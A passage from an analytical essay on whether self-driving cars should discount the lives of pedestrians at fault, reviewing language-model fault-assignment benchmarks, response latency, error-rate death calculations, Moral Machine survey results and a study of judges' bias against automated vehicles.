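*AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also tests whether a model can assign fault from crash videos. Trained annotators labelled 6,254 videos by who was mainly responsible, whether two parties shared responsibility equally, or whether there was no accident. These coarse categories suit the evidence that mock jurors ranked fault better than they measured it. The model finds the moment of impact, describes what happened, infers the cause, looks up the relevant traffic laws and then names the responsible party. A vehicle could not follow these steps before a crash, because the impact would not have happened yet.

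Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate responsibility in percentages instead. GPT-5 received ten frames from a dashcam video and written notes on the accident. It identified the party mainly at fault in 89 per cent of cases, and its estimate of the driver's share was off by 12.1 percentage points on average. Without the images, it identified the main party in only 62.6 per cent of cases. A smaller model trained on similar cases reached 96.7 per cent with images.

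The "correct" answers came from another language model, not a court, so these scores measure agreement with that model. Only 7 per cent of the cases involved pedestrians. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may well score higher, but they would still be judging a crash after it happened, with notes explaining its cause.

### Answers that arrive too late

Driving software typically updates its picture of the road and its plan 10 to 20 times a second, according to *LSRE* (2025). General-purpose language models are much slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), leading models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving while they computed. The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable.

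Smaller, specialised systems can be fast enough. *LSRE* describes a module that learned from a large model how to recognise risky situations. It answers in about a hundredth of a second. Jev, the model in *Jev with Foresight* (2026), takes about 0.13 seconds because it only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. The table shows how far a vehicle travels during these delays at 50 kilometres an hour. The systems did different tasks, so the table doesn't rank their ability.

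| System | Median or typical delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fable in *DrivingBench* | 22.2 seconds | 308 metres |
| Astra in *DrivingBench* | 4.9 seconds | 68 metres |
| Large model queried over a network in *LSRE* | 2.9 seconds | 41 metres |
| Jev | 0.13 seconds | 1.8 metres |
| Small module in *LSRE* | 0.009 seconds | 0.13 metres |

Two seconds before the choice arises in the running example, the pedestrians are about 38 metres away. A vehicle that waited 2.9 seconds for an answer would hit them before the answer arrived. Occasional very slow answers are a bigger worry than typical ones. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found that one reasoning model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 17.5 seconds on average and 103 seconds at worst.

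Another solution is to have a language model choose a plan in advance, as in *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026). The model attaches conditions that determine when the plan expires and what the vehicle does instead.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a real car to test SACA, a system for extreme emergencies that can ask a language model for a plan early. When a collision is 5.5 seconds away, SACA predicts how the scene might develop and looks for similar past cases. If it finds no close match, the language model picks from a list of manoeuvres that includes hard braking, swerving and a controlled skid. The car acts when the collision is 1.3 seconds away, which leaves the model 4.2 seconds to answer. If no suitable plan is ready, the car falls back on automatic emergency manoeuvres.

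In one test, a real car faced a simulated truck coming from the side and a pedestrian ahead. The model chose a skid that would let the truck hit the rear of the car, sparing both the pedestrian and the cabin. Over repeated trials, the average collision loss was 0.54, compared with 1.85 for a model without special training. But the model took 5.7 seconds to answer on average, and Zhao and colleagues left out every trial in which it took longer than 4.2 seconds. The results therefore show only how well the model chooses when it answers in time.

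Zhao and colleagues say the system also weighs legal and ethical factors, but their measure of loss can't test this because it depends only on the force of the impact and which side of the car is hit. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) has a related limitation, because it compares models with what human drivers did in an emergency, which isn't necessarily what they should have done. Its best model, Llama 3.3 70B, matched the drivers' evasive manoeuvres with an accuracy of 0.94.

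The fast systems save time by settling most of the question beforehand. Someone has to write Jev's list of possible answers, and the module in *LSRE* can only make distinctions it learned in training. If a vehicle judged fault this way, its designers would in effect have decided months earlier which signs mark a pedestrian as at fault.

### The cost of wrong findings

Suppose a vehicle applies a fault discount large enough that it stays in lane if it judges the two pedestrians to be at fault, and swerves otherwise. Suppose also that, whether or not the pedestrians are at fault, it misjudges fault 11 per cent of the time, the rate at which GPT-5 misidentified the main party. The table covers 1,000 emergencies like the running example. In 800 the pedestrians are at fault, and in 200 they have done nothing wrong, perhaps because a broken signal showed that they could cross.

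| Policy | Deaths of pedestrians at fault | Deaths of faultless pedestrians | Deaths on the kerb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Discount, no errors | 480 | 0 | 80 | 560 |
| Discount, 11% errors | 427 | 13 | 106 | 547 |

Figures are rounded. Oddly, the errors reduce the total. If *f* is the proportion of emergencies in which the pedestrians are at fault and *e* is the error rate, the expected deaths per emergency are

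0.4 + 0.2 × (*f* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *f*) × *e*)

The part in brackets is how often the vehicle finds fault, rightly or wrongly. Each such finding adds 0.2 deaths, because it makes the vehicle stay in lane. Most of the errors here are failures to detect real fault, which make the vehicle choose the option that kills fewer people.

But the discount is meant to protect people who did nothing wrong, and the errors raise deaths among them from 80 to about 120, still far below the 400 without a discount. An error rate of 11 per cent therefore doesn't defeat that purpose if most of the pedestrians really are at fault.

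It does much more damage if few of them are. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 emergencies involve pedestrians at fault. A third of the vehicle's findings of fault are then wrong, and it kills about 53 faultless pedestrians. Compared with having no discount, 54 fewer innocent people die in total, while 107 people at fault die. The discount causes more innocent deaths than it prevents when *f*, the share of emergencies that involve fault, is below *e* / (2 − *e*). That threshold is about 6 per cent at an 11 per cent error rate, and 23 per cent at GPT-5's error rate without images.

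When the system misses a pedestrian's fault, it endangers the person on the kerb, and when it wrongly finds fault, it endangers the pedestrians. The wrongful findings would follow a pattern, because a system that judges by position and signals would keep wrongly blaming people like the father who ran into the road after his child.

Using fault shares as weights would not avoid the problem. An error of 12 points could lower a correct share of 40 per cent to 28, which is below the one-third threshold for staying in lane.

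### What the public prefers

The best-known evidence that people might support a fault discount comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. On average, they preferred to spare pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally. This preference was weaker than the preferences for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. It was also weaker in poorer countries with weaker institutions.

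In the running example, the preference for saving more lives conflicts with the preference for sparing the law-abiding, and the experiment doesn't show how people would weigh a 0.3 chance of death against a 0.4 chance. Participants also knew who was crossing illegally and who would die, whereas a vehicle has to estimate both. Someone who favours sparing the law-abiding when guilt is certain may feel differently about a system that is wrong about guilt one time in nine.

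Other experiments have studied blame, and *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reviews several of them. In one, people thought it morally right to swerve and kill one person instead of five, whether a human or a machine was driving. Related work found that people held the machine more responsible for the choice. In another study, participants rated crashes by self-driving cars as more serious than crashes by human drivers, even when the victim died in both. They also held the self-driving car more responsible than a human driver when somebody else had caused the crash. People can thus approve of a manoeuvre in principle and still blame the machine that carries it out. The pattern can reverse when a human and a machine share control, as in the research on blame after a handover.

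### The study of judges

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges treat human and automated drivers alike. Their participants were 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at judicial conferences in the United States and Canada. In the first of two studies, the judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either the human driver's vision or the self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges also read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

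On average, the judges put 52 per cent of the fault on the self-driving taxi and 43 per cent on the human-driven one, which left the woman claiming damages with 48 and 57 per cent respectively. The judges came from states with a 51 per cent bar, where a claimant who bears 51 per cent or more of the fault recovers nothing. At these averages, she would recover 52 per cent of her loss from the self-driving taxi and nothing from the human-driven one, although she behaved in exactly the same way in both cases.

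In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and other judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference in averages came from the extremes. In the self-driving case, 6 per cent of judges awarded nothing, compared with 13 per cent in the human-driven case.

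Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret both results as bias. They also suggest a more charitable explanation for the fault shares, that judges expect more of a machine whose engineers had years to prepare for glare. Patrick Lin's argument about sudden emergencies supports that expectation. But the expectation can't explain the difference in damages, because the victim had the same injuries in both versions.

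This is another reason for designers not to use the fault shares that courts assign as weights. If they did, the vehicle would give the same careless pedestrian more protection merely because a computer was driving.

### What surveys can justify

Surveys are worth running because they can help manufacturers predict which crashes will cause outrage and help courts recognize a bias that judges may not notice in themselves. They also give the public some say in rules that companies would otherwise write alone. Kraus and colleagues object that expectations gathered this way are often contested and hard to apply in a real system, but that is a reason to ask better questions.

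A popular preference still needs a separate justification before it becomes a decision rule. The Moral Machine's participants also preferred to spare young people and people of higher social status. Germany's Ethics Commission prohibits distinctions by age, and few designers would defend one by status. Anyone who adopts the preference for the law-abiding but rejects these others needs a reason that justifies the discount without relying on popularity, such as Kauppinen's argument about fairness.

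The judges' answers have a similar limit. They are good evidence of what a manufacturer may have to pay, but if they reflect bias, programming vehicles to follow them would spread it. Researchers could run a more useful survey by showing people the deaths under each policy, including those caused by mistakes about fault, and asking which policy they would accept without knowing whether they would be in the road or on the kerb.
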